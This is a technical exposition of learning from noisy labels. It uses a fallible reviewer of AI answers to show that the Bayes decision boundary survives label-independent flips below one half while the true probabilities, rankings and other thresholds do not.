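# Recovering the Bayes decision boundary, but not the true label probabilities, from noisy labels

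## What can noisy labels tell us, and what do we want from them?

Label noise is error in the labels a classifier learns from. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. It usually learns from examples that people have already sorted. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists causes including human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failures and, in fields such as finance and security, deliberate manipulation. The oldest theory of label noise assumes that every example is equally likely to be mislabeled.

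Labelling error rates often vary from input to input. Someone who checks answers, for example, will misjudge a long proof more often than a date. When the error rate varies in an unknown way, the labels usually fail to determine how probable each true label is, however many of them one collects. With two categories, they can still determine the best yes-or-no decision on every input if the labeller errs less than half the time on each input, at a rate that does not depend on which label is true. The missing probabilities matter because many uses of a classifier need more than the decision.

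### A reviewer who is sometimes wrong

Suppose a company employs a reviewer to mark each answer written by an AI system as 1 for acceptable or 0 for flawed. The reviewer is competent but sometimes makes mistakes. The input X consists of the question, the answer and anything else the classifier receives. The clean label Y is the correct verdict, and the noisy label Ỹ is the reviewer's verdict. The learner receives pairs (X, Ỹ) but never Y.

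Each input x has two probabilities. The clean posterior η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the probability that an answer with these features is acceptable. The noisy posterior η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x) is the probability that the reviewer marks it acceptable. With unlimited data from the reviewer, we could compute η̃(x) exactly, since it is the frequency of 1s among the reviewer's marks for answers with features x. η(x) is the same frequency among the true labels, which nobody recorded.

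The flip rate connects the two. For acceptable answers it is ρ1(x), the probability that the reviewer marks such an answer 0, and for flawed answers it is ρ0(x), the probability that the reviewer marks one 1. A mark of 1 can arise in two ways: the answer is acceptable and the reviewer gets it right, or the answer is flawed and the reviewer gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) · η(x) + ρ0(x) · (1 − η(x)).

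Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) build their analysis on this formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. The formula simplifies when the reviewer is equally likely to err on acceptable and flawed answers with the same features. The flips are then label-independent, so a single rate ρ(x) applies to both kinds of answer, and η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η). The rate can still vary freely across inputs.

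This formula combines two easily confused kinds of uncertainty. First, the clean label can be uncertain given the input. Whether a piece of advice is acceptable may depend on circumstances the user never mentioned, so that of two answers with identical features, one is fine and the other is not. Even a perfect reviewer who knew those circumstances would mark some of these answers 1 and others 0, so η would lie strictly between 0 and 1. Second, the real reviewer makes mistakes. Menon and colleagues use the word "noise" only for this second kind of uncertainty.

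Labels can look random because labellers make mistakes or because the classes overlap. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a standard introduction by von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), says the distinction doesn't matter for learning, since a single conditional probability covers both cases. That is correct if the goal is to predict more labels from the same source. The distinction does matter if the goal is to predict the clean label, because class overlap is part of what we want to learn, while labelling errors obscure it.

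*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) points out that the noisy label, the clean label and the best guess for the same input may differ. Suppose 70% of answers of a certain type are acceptable, so the best guess for any one of them is 1. If one of these answers is flawed but a reviewer misses the flaw and marks it 1, the noisy label matches the best guess and both are wrong.

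### Four kinds of answer

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the reviewer handles four kinds of answer, with label-independent flips in each.

| Kind of answer | Clean posterior η | Flip rate ρ | Noisy posterior η̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| B: practical advice | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| D: long technical proofs | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.547 |

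Of 10,000 proofs of kind D, 9,700 are sound and 300 are flawed. The reviewer can barely follow them and errs 45% of the time, whether the proof is sound or flawed. So 5,335 of the sound proofs (55%) and 135 of the flawed ones (45%) get a 1. That makes 5,470 marks of 1 in 10,000, or η̃ = 0.547.

Kind D is the safest of the four, with 3 flawed answers in 100, while kind B has 30 in 100. Yet the reviewer's marks are nearly the same for both, at 0.547 for D and 0.54 for B. More marks from the same reviewer would make these figures more precise, but would not show that B is flawed ten times as often as D. Kind A looks far better than D in the marks, although it is slightly worse.

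The Bayes classifier has the lowest error rate on clean labels of any classifier that uses the same inputs. With two classes, it predicts 1 when η(x) exceeds one half, so here it accepts A, B and D and rejects C. The Bayes decision boundary is the set of inputs where η crosses one half and the prediction changes. On each input, the classifier is wrong with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller, and this averages to 19.5% if the four kinds of input are equally common.

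A classifier's excess risk is how much more often it errs than the Bayes classifier does. A rule that wrongly rejected kind B would err on 70% of those answers instead of 30%, which would add 10 percentage points to its error rate over the whole mix. Wrongly rejecting kind D would add 23.5. If the same two rules were scored against the reviewer's marks, the penalties would be only 2 and 2.35 points, which are nearly equal. Diochnos uses "risk" only when the labels are uncorrupted, and otherwise refers to a rule's disagreement rate with a possibly faulty source. The Bayes classifier disagrees with this reviewer 37% of the time.

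A learner can recover a quantity from noisy labels, even in principle, only if the quantity is identified, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) defines this formally: different values of the unknown parameters must always produce different distributions of observations. The clean posterior is not identified, because different values of it can produce the same noisy posterior. For example, a noisy posterior of 0.54 arises from η = 0.70 with a flip rate of 0.40, as in kind B, but also from η = 0.54 with a perfect reviewer and from η = 0.90 with a flip rate of 0.45. Identification can fail even when the flip rates don't vary with the input. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026)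 constructs a case where the noise depends only on the true class, yet different error rates and clean distributions yield exactly the same noisy data.

Noisy labels can determine the Bayes classifier even when they don't determine the probabilities. All three explanations of 0.54 put η above one half, so the best verdict is "acceptable" under each of them. The same is true for every flip rate below one half, provided the flips are label-independent. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers unknown error rates that may differ between the true classes but don't depend on the input. In that setting, even if the proportions of the clean classes are fixed in advance, the noisy data determine the Bayes classifier in general only when there are two classes and they are equally common.

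### Why the problem arises in oversight

People who train and check AI systems depend on reviewers like this one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants, people judge a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works while the judges can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked what would happen when they could not, for example when a system writes a million lines of very complicated code. They used small models as stand-ins for the people. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1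 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks. On the data used for ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses people prefer, the large models usually recovered about a tenth. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

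Later results on the same problem are better. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five more days, and their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against correct labels, and an overseer who has only fallible verdicts has no such server. The full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one method very close to the formula above. It estimates how the weak labeller's error rates vary with the features of each example, then works back to a probability for the true label. This method recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task. When the team adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and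 Anthropic's production training setup, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise of the measurement.

### Side, order and level

At a minimum, the company could want to learn from its reviewer's marks whether η(x) is above or below one half for each input. The Bayes classifier depends only on this, and knowing it is enough if the company's only choice is to accept or reject and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the table, the noisy posterior is on the same side of one half as η(x) for every input.

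The order is the ranking of inputs by η. A company that can afford a second opinion on a quarter of its answers wants to send the riskiest ones, so it needs to know which answers are riskier, but not by how much. The true order from safest to riskiest is D, A, B, C, but the reviewer's marks give A, D, B, C. The riskiest kind still comes last here, but with other flip rates the ranking could swap any two kinds whose η values are on the same side of one half.

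We may also want the level, the value of η(x) itself. Suppose releasing a flawed answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a good one. The best rule then releases an answer only when η exceeds 0.9, so it releases A and D but withholds B. Knowing only that all three lie above one half is not enough to apply this rule, and a company that applied the 0.9 cut-off to the noisy posterior would release nothing.

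Calibration is a requirement on the level of a score that is weaker than knowing η. A score s is calibrated if, among the cases given confidence p, a share p turn out true, so that P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p for every value p that s takes. If the four kinds are equally common, 75.5% of all answers are acceptable, and a score of 0.755 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. The noisy posterior is calibrated to the reviewer's approval rather than to whether an answer is acceptable. Among answers with a score of 0.547, the reviewer approves 54.7%, but 97% are acceptable. The same concern applies to weak-to-strong supervision, where *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the strong model's calibration error in terms of the weak model's.

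Narasimhan and Agarwal, in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, treat side, order and level as three separate learning problems and study when a solution to one can be converted into a solution to another. Thresholding a good estimate of the level at one half gives the side, and sorting by it gives the order. A classifier that gives only the side does not in general give the level. A good ranking can be converted into a good classifier or a good probability estimate, but this takes a modest extra sample of labelled cases to fix the scale. In their setting the labels in that sample are clean. If the company got those labels from the same reviewer, it would fix the scale to η̃, and its probability estimates for the proofs would still be wrong.

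## Why does the one-half threshold survive when flips stay below one half?

In the running example, the reviewer's marks put every kind of answer on the correct side of one half, including the proofs, where the reviewer errs 45% of the time. A short calculation explains this. For label-independent flips, the formula for the noisy posterior simplifies to η̃ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

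η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − 1/2).

If the flip rate at x is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive and at most 1. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is then on the same side of one half as the clean posterior η(x), but usually closer to one half. If η(x) is exactly one half, so is η̃(x).

| Kind of answer | η − 1/2 | 1 − 2ρ | η̃ − 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | +0.45 | 0.80 | +0.36 |
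| B: practical advice | +0.20 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| C: replies to vague requests | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| D: long technical proofs | +0.47 | 0.10 | +0.047 |

A reviewer with flip rate ρ produces the same marks, on average, as one who tosses a fair coin for a share 2ρ of the answers and marks the rest correctly. On the proofs, the second reviewer would toss the coin for 90% of the answers. The coin favours neither verdict, so the remaining 10%, which are marked correctly, determine which verdict is in the majority.

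Menon and colleagues prove this identity and conclude that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. The learner only has to predict the reviewer's marks as well as possible and answer 1 wherever a mark of 1 is more likely than not. It doesn't need to know or estimate the flip rate anywhere.

### From the same best classifier to a bound on errors

With limited data, a learner only gets close to the best classifier for the noisy labels. We would like to know how close it then is to the best classifier for the clean ones. Call a classifier's noisy excess risk the amount by which it disagrees with the noisy labels more often than the best possible rule does. Menon and colleagues show that if no flip rate exceeds ρmax, and ρmax is below one half, then

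excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρmax).

The proof is short when the loss is 0-1 loss, which simply counts mistakes. Take any classifier h and an input x where h differs from the Bayes classifier. One of the two is wrong with probability η(x) and the other with probability 1 − η(x), so choosing h's answer adds 2|η(x) − 1/2| to the probability of a mistake. The excess risk of h is the average of this cost over all inputs, counting zero wherever h agrees with the Bayes classifier. By the identity above,

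2|η(x) − 1/2| = 2|η̃(x) − 1/2| / (1 − 2ρ(x)) ≤ 2|η̃(x) − 1/2| / (1 − 2ρmax).

When h disagrees with the best classifier at x, its probability of error on the noisy label is higher by 2|η̃(x) − 1/2|. The best classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels, so h has excess error on the same inputs in both cases. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

This explains why the penalties in the running example were so much smaller when measured against the reviewer's marks than against the truth. For wrongly rejecting practical advice, the true penalty was 5 times the measured one, which is 1/(1 − 2 × 0.40). For the proofs, it was 10 times. The proofs have the highest flip rate, so the bound also gives a factor of 10. Because the example reaches the bound, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

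The bound implies that if a learning method's noisy excess risk shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so does its excess risk. Statisticians call this property consistency. But the factor 1/(1 − 2ρmax) grows quickly as ρmax approaches one half, from 10 at a flip rate of 0.45 to 50 at 0.49 and 500 at 0.499. With a factor of 500, a noisy excess risk of 0.2 percentage points gives a bound of 100%, which every classifier satisfies.

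Even if it is rare, the input with the highest flip rate also sets the factor for all the others. Suppose the reviewer errs 10% of the time on nearly every answer but 49.9% of the time on one answer in 10,000. If a classifier has a noisy excess risk of 0.1 percentage points, the bound on its excess risk is 50 points, although mistakes on the rare answers could add at most 0.01 points.

Menon and colleagues also give a bound that depends less heavily on ρmax. Write W for the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ(X)) over all inputs. For 0-1 loss and any α between 0 and 1,

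excess risk ≤ (noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρmax))^(1−α) · W^α.

At α = 0, the bound is the original one. At α = 1/2, it contains only the square root of 1/(1 − 2ρmax), so it grows more slowly as the worst flip rate nears one half. The average W gives little weight to rare inputs with high flip rates. However, the bound also shrinks more slowly as the classifier improves, because it contains the square root of the noisy excess risk.

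The softer bound is a weighted geometric mean of the original bound and W. Because W is never below 1, the softer bound can be smaller than the original only when the original exceeds 100%. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, W is about 1.3, and the softer bound with α = 1/2 is about 81 points, compared with 50 for the original.

Setting the bad inputs aside works better. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the "relative signal strength" of an input, which for two classes and label-independent flips equals 1 − 2ρ(x) wherever η(x) is not one half. They show that for any κ above zero,

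excess risk ≤ (share of inputs with signal strength at most κ) + noisy excess risk / κ.

A mistake on an input counts for at most 1, so the inputs set aside can add no more than their share of all inputs. On the rest, the earlier proof applies with κ in place of 1 − 2ρmax. In the example, setting aside the one answer in 10,000 gives a bound of 0.01 + 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.135 points, compared with 50.

An experiment by Menon and colleagues on synthetic data shows how pessimistic the worst-case factor 1/(1 − 2ρmax) can be. They drew 5,000 points in the plane, labeled each by its side of a straight line, and then flipped labels at a rate that rose to one half at the line, which makes the factor infinite. They estimated the noisy posterior from these labels and thresholded it at one half. The resulting classifier was correct on 99.46% of 5,000 clean test points. Few points lie very close to the line,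 so the near-random labels there did little harm.

### Which losses does the noise leave alone?

Learning algorithms rarely minimise the number of mistakes directly, because it jumps as the classifier changes and is hard to optimise. They usually give each input a score v, predict 1 when v is positive, and minimise a smoother penalty called a surrogate loss. Write ℓ1(v) for the loss when the label is 1 and ℓ0(v) for the loss when it is 0. With label-independent flips, the expected losses at an input x satisfy

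noisy expected loss = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · clean expected loss + ρ(x) · (ℓ1(v) + ℓ0(v)).

If ℓ1(v) + ℓ0(v) is the same constant for every score, the last term doesn't depend on v. The noise then only rescales and shifts the expected loss, so the best score at each input stays the same. 0-1 loss has this property because any prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) shows that the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses, which are smoother versions of 0-1 loss that level off for extreme scores, have it too. The standard convex losses are easier to minimise but lack this property.

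Logistic loss, the usual choice for training classifiers to output probabilities, is one of the losses that fail. Its two parts, log(1 + e^(−v)) and log(1 + e^v), sum to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 4.04 at a score of 4. Label noise therefore adds a penalty on confident scores that grows with the flip rate. For the proofs, the best score falls from 3.48 with clean labels to 0.19 with the reviewer's marks.

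The best score under logistic loss is log(η̃/(1 − η̃)), which is positive exactly when η̃ exceeds one half. The noise changes this score but not its sign, so the clean and noisy scores give the same classification. A model flexible enough to reach the best score at every input therefore recovers the Bayes classifier from logistic loss as well. Menon and colleagues make the argument in two steps. First, standard results on surrogate losses guarantee that minimising a suitable convex loss on noisy labels drives the noisy excess risk to zero, even if the loss lacks the constant-sum property. Their own bound then shows that the clean excess risk also goes to zero.

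When ℓ1(v) + ℓ0(v) is constant, the best score depends only on whether η is above or below one half, which is partly why these losses are immune to the noise. Under sigmoid loss, for example, the best score is as large as possible whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. Logistic loss does give a probability, but it is the probability that the reviewer marks the answer acceptable rather than η.

### From constant to varying flip rates

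The factor 1 − 2ρ appeared in the theory well before anyone allowed the flip rate to vary. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, supposed that some rule sorts every input perfectly and that each label is flipped independently with the same probability ρ, below one half. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from searches that sometimes miss a hidden stash. A candidate rule that differs from the true one on a share d of the inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

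d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the noisy labels least often. A rule with d above ε disagrees with them more often by at least ε(1 − 2ρ), so with enough examples the learner can tell the two apart by counting disagreements. As ρ approaches one half, this gap shrinks and the learner needs more examples.

With a constant flip rate, the noise preserves the ranking of candidate rules, since disagreement with the noisy labels rises steadily with d. Diochnos gives this as the reason why choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works under such noise. When the flip rate varies, the best rule still ranks first, but the order of the others can change. In the running example, a rule that wrongly rejects practical advice adds 10 points to the true error rate, while one that wrongly accepts replies to vague requests adds 5. The same mistakes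 add 2 and 3 points to the error rate measured against the reviewer's marks. A company choosing between these two rules by their agreement with the reviewer would therefore pick the worse one, however many marks it collected.

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, let the flip rate depend on the input. They found that minimising 0-1 loss tolerates such noise, while minimising squared error tolerates only a constant rate. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the result for varying rates requires some candidate classifier to make no mistakes on clean data. They then extended the result from 0-1 loss to every loss whose values for the two labels sum to a constant. A loss such as the sigmoid is never exactly zero, but they show that a classifier with no mistakes on clean data is still enough if the sigmoid is steep enough.

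When the best candidate has a small nonzero clean risk ε, Ghosh and colleagues bound the clean risk of the classifier chosen on noisy data by ε/(1 − 2ρmax). With flip rates of up to 40%, the bound is 5ε. It covers total error, not the excess over the best possible error, so it doesn't shrink to ε even with unlimited data. In the running example, the Bayes classifier errs 19.5% of the time and ρmax is 0.45, which gives a useless bound of 195%.

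Ghosh and colleagues argue that requiring a perfect classifier is less restrictive than it looks. We can treat the Bayes classifier's answer as the correct label and count every departure from it as noise, even when the cause is overlap between the classes. For practical advice, the correct label would then always be "acceptable", and the reviewer's flip rate would be 46% instead of 40%. This is legitimate if the aim is to find the best decision, but it changes which label counts as correct, so the Bayes classifier has an error rate of zero even though 30% of the advice it accepts is flawed.

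Menon and colleagues allow any amount of overlap between the classes, so they don't need a perfect classifier, but they do require that the learner can choose from a rich enough set of classifiers. Their theorem that the best classifiers for clean and noisy labels are the same concerns the best of all possible classifiers, whereas the result of Ghosh and colleagues holds for any set of candidates.

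### What the result needs

At each input, the chance of a flip must not depend on the true label. The overall error rates on acceptable and flawed answers can still differ. If the four kinds are equally common, the reviewer errs on 29.5% of acceptable answers and 26.4% of flawed ones, because acceptable answers include more of the proofs. The assumption holds because the two rates are equal within each kind. If they differed within a kind, the noisy posterior could cross one half at a different place from the clean one.

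The learner must also be able to choose its answer for each input freely. A model limited to straight-line boundaries may have to misclassify some inputs to get others right, and the noise changes which trade-off looks best. Cannings and Fan (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, found that a flexible method that classifies each point by its nearest neighbours is robust to imperfect labels, but that linear discriminant analysis, which fits a single straight boundary, typically does not converge to the best classifier unless the two classes are equally common.

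*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that, under these conditions, the simplest approach, choosing the classifier that disagrees least often with the noisy labels, achieves the best possible bound on excess risk in terms of the noise level. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using signal strength.

Finally, the flip rate must be below one half on every input, not just on average. If the reviewer's flip rate on the proofs were one half, η̃ would be 0.5 whatever the value of η, and no learner could tell from the marks which verdict is better, however much data it had. If the rate were 0.55, η̃ would be 0.453, and a learner with unlimited data would reject the proofs, although 97% of them are sound. This would add 23.5 points to its error rate over the whole mix, even though the reviewer's average flip rate would still be 31%. A sufficiently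 flexible learner would still choose the better verdict on the other three kinds.

Angluin and Laird noticed that labels flipped at a constant rate above one half still carry information, but as much about the opposite rule as about the true one. Knowing that the reviewer is right more often than wrong is enough to choose between a rule and its opposite. When flip rates vary, the learner needs to know this for every input and cannot learn it from the marks. For example, a noisy posterior of 0.453 could come from a sound kind of proof and a reviewer who is usually wrong, or from a kind that is flawed 54.7% of the time and a perfect reviewer. Zhu and colleagues show that if all we know is that the signal may be weak or reversed on a share ε of the inputs, every learning method has an expected excess risk of at least ε/2 on some two-class problem, however much noisy data it has.

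## What stays unknown, and what breaks, when only the one-half threshold survives?

If labels flip with a probability that is below one half and doesn't depend on the true label, a learner can find which side of one half η(x) is on, but usually not η(x) itself. Two situations that produce identical noisy labels but have different values of η are enough to prove this.

### Two worlds with the same marks

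Suppose the reviewer approves 60% of a certain kind of answer. In one world, the reviewer never errs and 60% of these answers are acceptable. In the other, all of them are acceptable and the reviewer wrongly rejects 40%. The formula η̃ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ gives the same noisy posterior for both:

error-free reviewer: (1 − 0) × 0.6 + 0 = 0.6

error-prone reviewer: (1 − 0.8) × 1 + 0.4 = 0.6

The same construction works for a whole dataset if the noisy posterior η̃ is never exactly one half. In the world with the error-free reviewer, η = η̃ and ρ = 0 everywhere. In the other world, η is 1 where η̃ is above one half and 0 where it is below, and ρ is the smaller of η̃ and 1 − η̃. Each input then has the same chance of a mark of 1 in both worlds, so the pairs (X, Ỹ) have the same distribution. Given the same data, any learning method must give the same estimate in both worlds. For the answers with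 60% approval, η is 0.6 in one world and 1 in the other, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them, however many marks the company collects.

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) reports that mainstream research usually treats input-dependent flip rates as unidentifiable. The paper adds the assumption that each input splits into a part that contributes to labelling errors and a part that doesn't, and shows that the rates become identifiable if the learner can recover the first part.

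*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) shows that when the flip rates depend only on the true label, the learned posterior is the clean posterior η multiplied by one constant and added to another. Those two constants would be enough to recover η everywhere. If the rates vary with the input, the learner would need a number for every input.

The construction assumes one mark per answer. If two reviewers marked the same answer, they would always agree in the error-free world. In the other world, they would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if their mistakes were independent. When the flip rate doesn't depend on the true label, the agreement rate is enough to work out ρ. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that a more general model requires at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per example for identification with C classes,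 or three labels for two classes.

The ambiguity also disappears if the input determines the clean label, because η is then always 0 or 1, and knowing which side of one half it falls on gives its exact value. This may be true of proofs if the classifier receives the full text, since each proof is either sound or flawed. The reviewer's flip rate would then have to be below one half for each proof. The input does not determine the label for advice whose quality depends on circumstances the user never mentioned.

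### How far can η be from η̃?

Solving the identity from Menon and colleagues for η gives

η = 1/2 + (η̃ − 1/2) / (1 − 2ρ).

Suppose η̃ is above one half. If ρ is zero, η equals η̃. η rises with ρ and reaches 1 at ρ = 1 − η̃. A higher flip rate is impossible because it would push η above 1, so η can be any value in [η̃, 1]. If η̃ is below one half, the interval is [0, η̃]. If η̃ is exactly one half, so is η. A noisy posterior of 0.5 therefore determines η exactly, but even a slightly higher one, such as 0.501, allows any value from 0.501 to 1.

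A known cap on the flip rate can narrow the interval. If ρ is at most ρmax and η̃ is above one half, then

η̃ ≤ η ≤ min(1, 1/2 + (η̃ − 1/2) / (1 − 2ρmax)).

For answers with 60% approval, a cap of 10% puts η between 0.6 and 0.625, and a cap of 30% puts it between 0.6 and 0.75. A cap of 40% or more doesn't help, because the marks already rule out a higher flip rate. In the running example, a cap of 45% gives these intervals:

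| Kind of answer | η̃ | Possible η, no cap | Possible η, cap of 45% | True η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.86 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.95 |
| B: practical advice | 0.54 | 0.54 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 | 0.40 |
| D: long technical proofs | 0.547 | 0.547 to 1 | 0.547 to 0.97 | 0.97 |

The company can't infer the cap on the flip rate from the marks, because a flip rate of zero is consistent with any marks. If it wrongly assumed a cap of 20%, it would conclude that η for the proofs is between 0.547 and 0.578, and more marks would never reveal the mistake. Wrongly assuming a constant flip rate would also mislead it. The marks on factual answers rule out a rate above 14% there, so the company would apply the same limit to the proofs and conclude that their η is between 0.547 and 0.565.

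The interval always extends from η̃ away from one half, so the noisy posterior probability of the better verdict is never higher than the true one. If the reviewer approves 80% of the answers with a given set of features, at least 80% of those answers are acceptable. This depends on three conditions.

At each input, the probability of a flip must be the same for both true labels. Suppose only 40% of answers of a certain kind are acceptable. A reviewer who approves every acceptable answer and a third of the flawed ones would approve 60% of them, which puts the approval rate on the wrong side of one-half.

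The flip rate must also be below one half on every input, as the one-half result requires.

Finally, the confidence in question must be η̃(x) itself. A trained model's score may be higher than η̃(x) because the model is overconfident. Even a score that is perfectly calibrated to the reviewer's marks can overstate the probability that an answer is acceptable if the model can't distinguish inputs with different flip rates. Suppose a model can't tell factual answers from replies to vague requests, and the vague requests are four times as common. The reviewer approves 52.4% of this mixture, but only 51% of it is acceptable. The flips are label-independent within each kind, but across the mixture the reviewer rejects 16% of acceptable answers and approves 20% of flawed ones.

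### Every other threshold depends on the flip rate

If releasing a flawed answer does c times as much harm as withholding a good one, the best rule releases an answer when η exceeds t = c/(1 + c), which is 0.9 for c = 9. Proposition 5 of Menon and colleagues translates such a threshold into one for the noisy posterior. With label-independent flips below one half,

η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t).

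The proof takes one step. At a fixed flip rate, η̃ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ increases with η, so η exceeds t exactly when η̃ exceeds its value at η = t. That value is (1 − 2ρ)t + ρ, which equals t + ρ(1 − 2t). The flip rate drops out only at t = 1/2. At t = 0.9, the required noisy threshold is 0.9 − 0.8ρ(x):

| Kind of answer | ρ | Required noisy threshold | η̃ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.86 | release |
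| B: practical advice | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 | withhold |
| D: long technical proofs | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.547 | release |

A single noisy threshold of 0.545 would also give the right action for all three, but only by luck, and the company couldn't find it from the marks. If the reviewer's flip rate on proofs were 46% instead of 45%, the proofs' noisy posterior would fall to 0.538, below that of practical advice. No single threshold would then let the company release the proofs and withhold the advice.

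When t is above one half, the required threshold on the noisy posterior is never higher than t. The company can therefore safely release any answer whose noisy posterior exceeds 0.9, although the example has none. If it knows the flip rate is at most 45%, it can also withhold any answer whose noisy posterior is 0.54 or less, which includes B and C. It still can't decide about A and D, the two kinds it should release.

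Using the one-half threshold can be worse than releasing nothing. If withholding a good answer does 1 unit of harm, releasing a flawed one does 9, and the four kinds of answer are equally common, then the best rule causes an average harm of 0.455 per answer. Releasing nothing causes 0.755. The Bayes classifier causes 0.955, because it releases the practical advice, 30% of which is flawed.

### Which objectives fail?

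For several objectives, the table compares the best result when η is known with the result of treating the reviewer's marks as the truth. The four kinds are again equally common.

| Objective | With η known | With η̃ in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, errors weighted 9 to 1 | release A and D | release nothing |
| Lowest balanced error | accept A and D | accept A |
| Highest F1 for finding flaws | flag C | flag B, C and D |
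| Ranking from safest to riskiest | D, A, B, C | A, D, B, C |
| Lowest achievable error rate | 19.5% | 37.3% |
| Probability that a proof is acceptable | 0.97 | 0.547 |

**Balanced error** is the average of the error rate on acceptable answers and the error rate on flawed ones. A classifier cannot score well on it by always predicting the more common class. Let π be the share of all answers that are acceptable. Accepting an answer reduces the first error rate in proportion to η/π and raises the second in proportion to (1 − η)/(1 − π), so the best rule accepts when η exceeds π, which is 0.755 here. A learner that uses the reviewer's marks compares η̃ with the reviewer's overall approval rate of 0.597 and rejects the proofs, which raises the true balanced error from 22% to 37%.

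The best classifier for balanced error can still be recovered if the flip rates are constant within each true class, even if they differ between the two classes. The same increasing linear function then maps η to η̃ and π to the overall approval rate, so η̃ exceeds the approval rate exactly when η exceeds π. Menon and colleagues point out that this doesn't extend to flip rates that vary with the input, even when those rates don't depend on the true label.

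**F1** is a common measure of success at finding rare cases. For finding flawed answers, it equals 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of flaws caught, fp the number of good answers flagged by mistake and fn the number of flaws missed. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best rule flags a case when its probability of being positive (here, flawed) is at least half the best achievable F1. The threshold therefore never exceeds one half, and it equals one half only if a perfect F1 is possible. In the example, the best F1 is 0.606 and the threshold is 0.303, so the rule does not flag practical advice, whose 30% flaw rate is just below the threshold. When F1 is calculated from the reviewer's marks instead, the best F1 appears to be 0.639, giving a threshold of 0.319. The reviewer rejects 45.3% of the proofs, so the rule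 now flags proofs, even though they are the safest kind of answer, and its true F1 is only 0.467.

Unlike a threshold set by error costs, the F1 threshold depends on all the other cases. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. The best rule flags it if every other case is less likely to be positive, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5. They also show that when a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. Noise pushes a learner towards this outcome, because flip rates close to one half make all noisy posteriors nearly equal.

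*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that for the wider family of F-scores, the best classifier also compares η with a single threshold that depends on the distribution. The learner doesn't need η itself, because *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as η can achieve the best F-measure with the right threshold. If noise preserved that order, the learner would only have to find the threshold, but label-independent flips don't always preserve it.

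**Ranking** fails because a difference in flip rates can outweigh a difference in η. Menon and colleagues separate the two effects. For any inputs x and x′,

η̃(x) − η̃(x′) = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − η(x′)) + (ρ(x) − ρ(x′)) · (1 − 2η(x′)).

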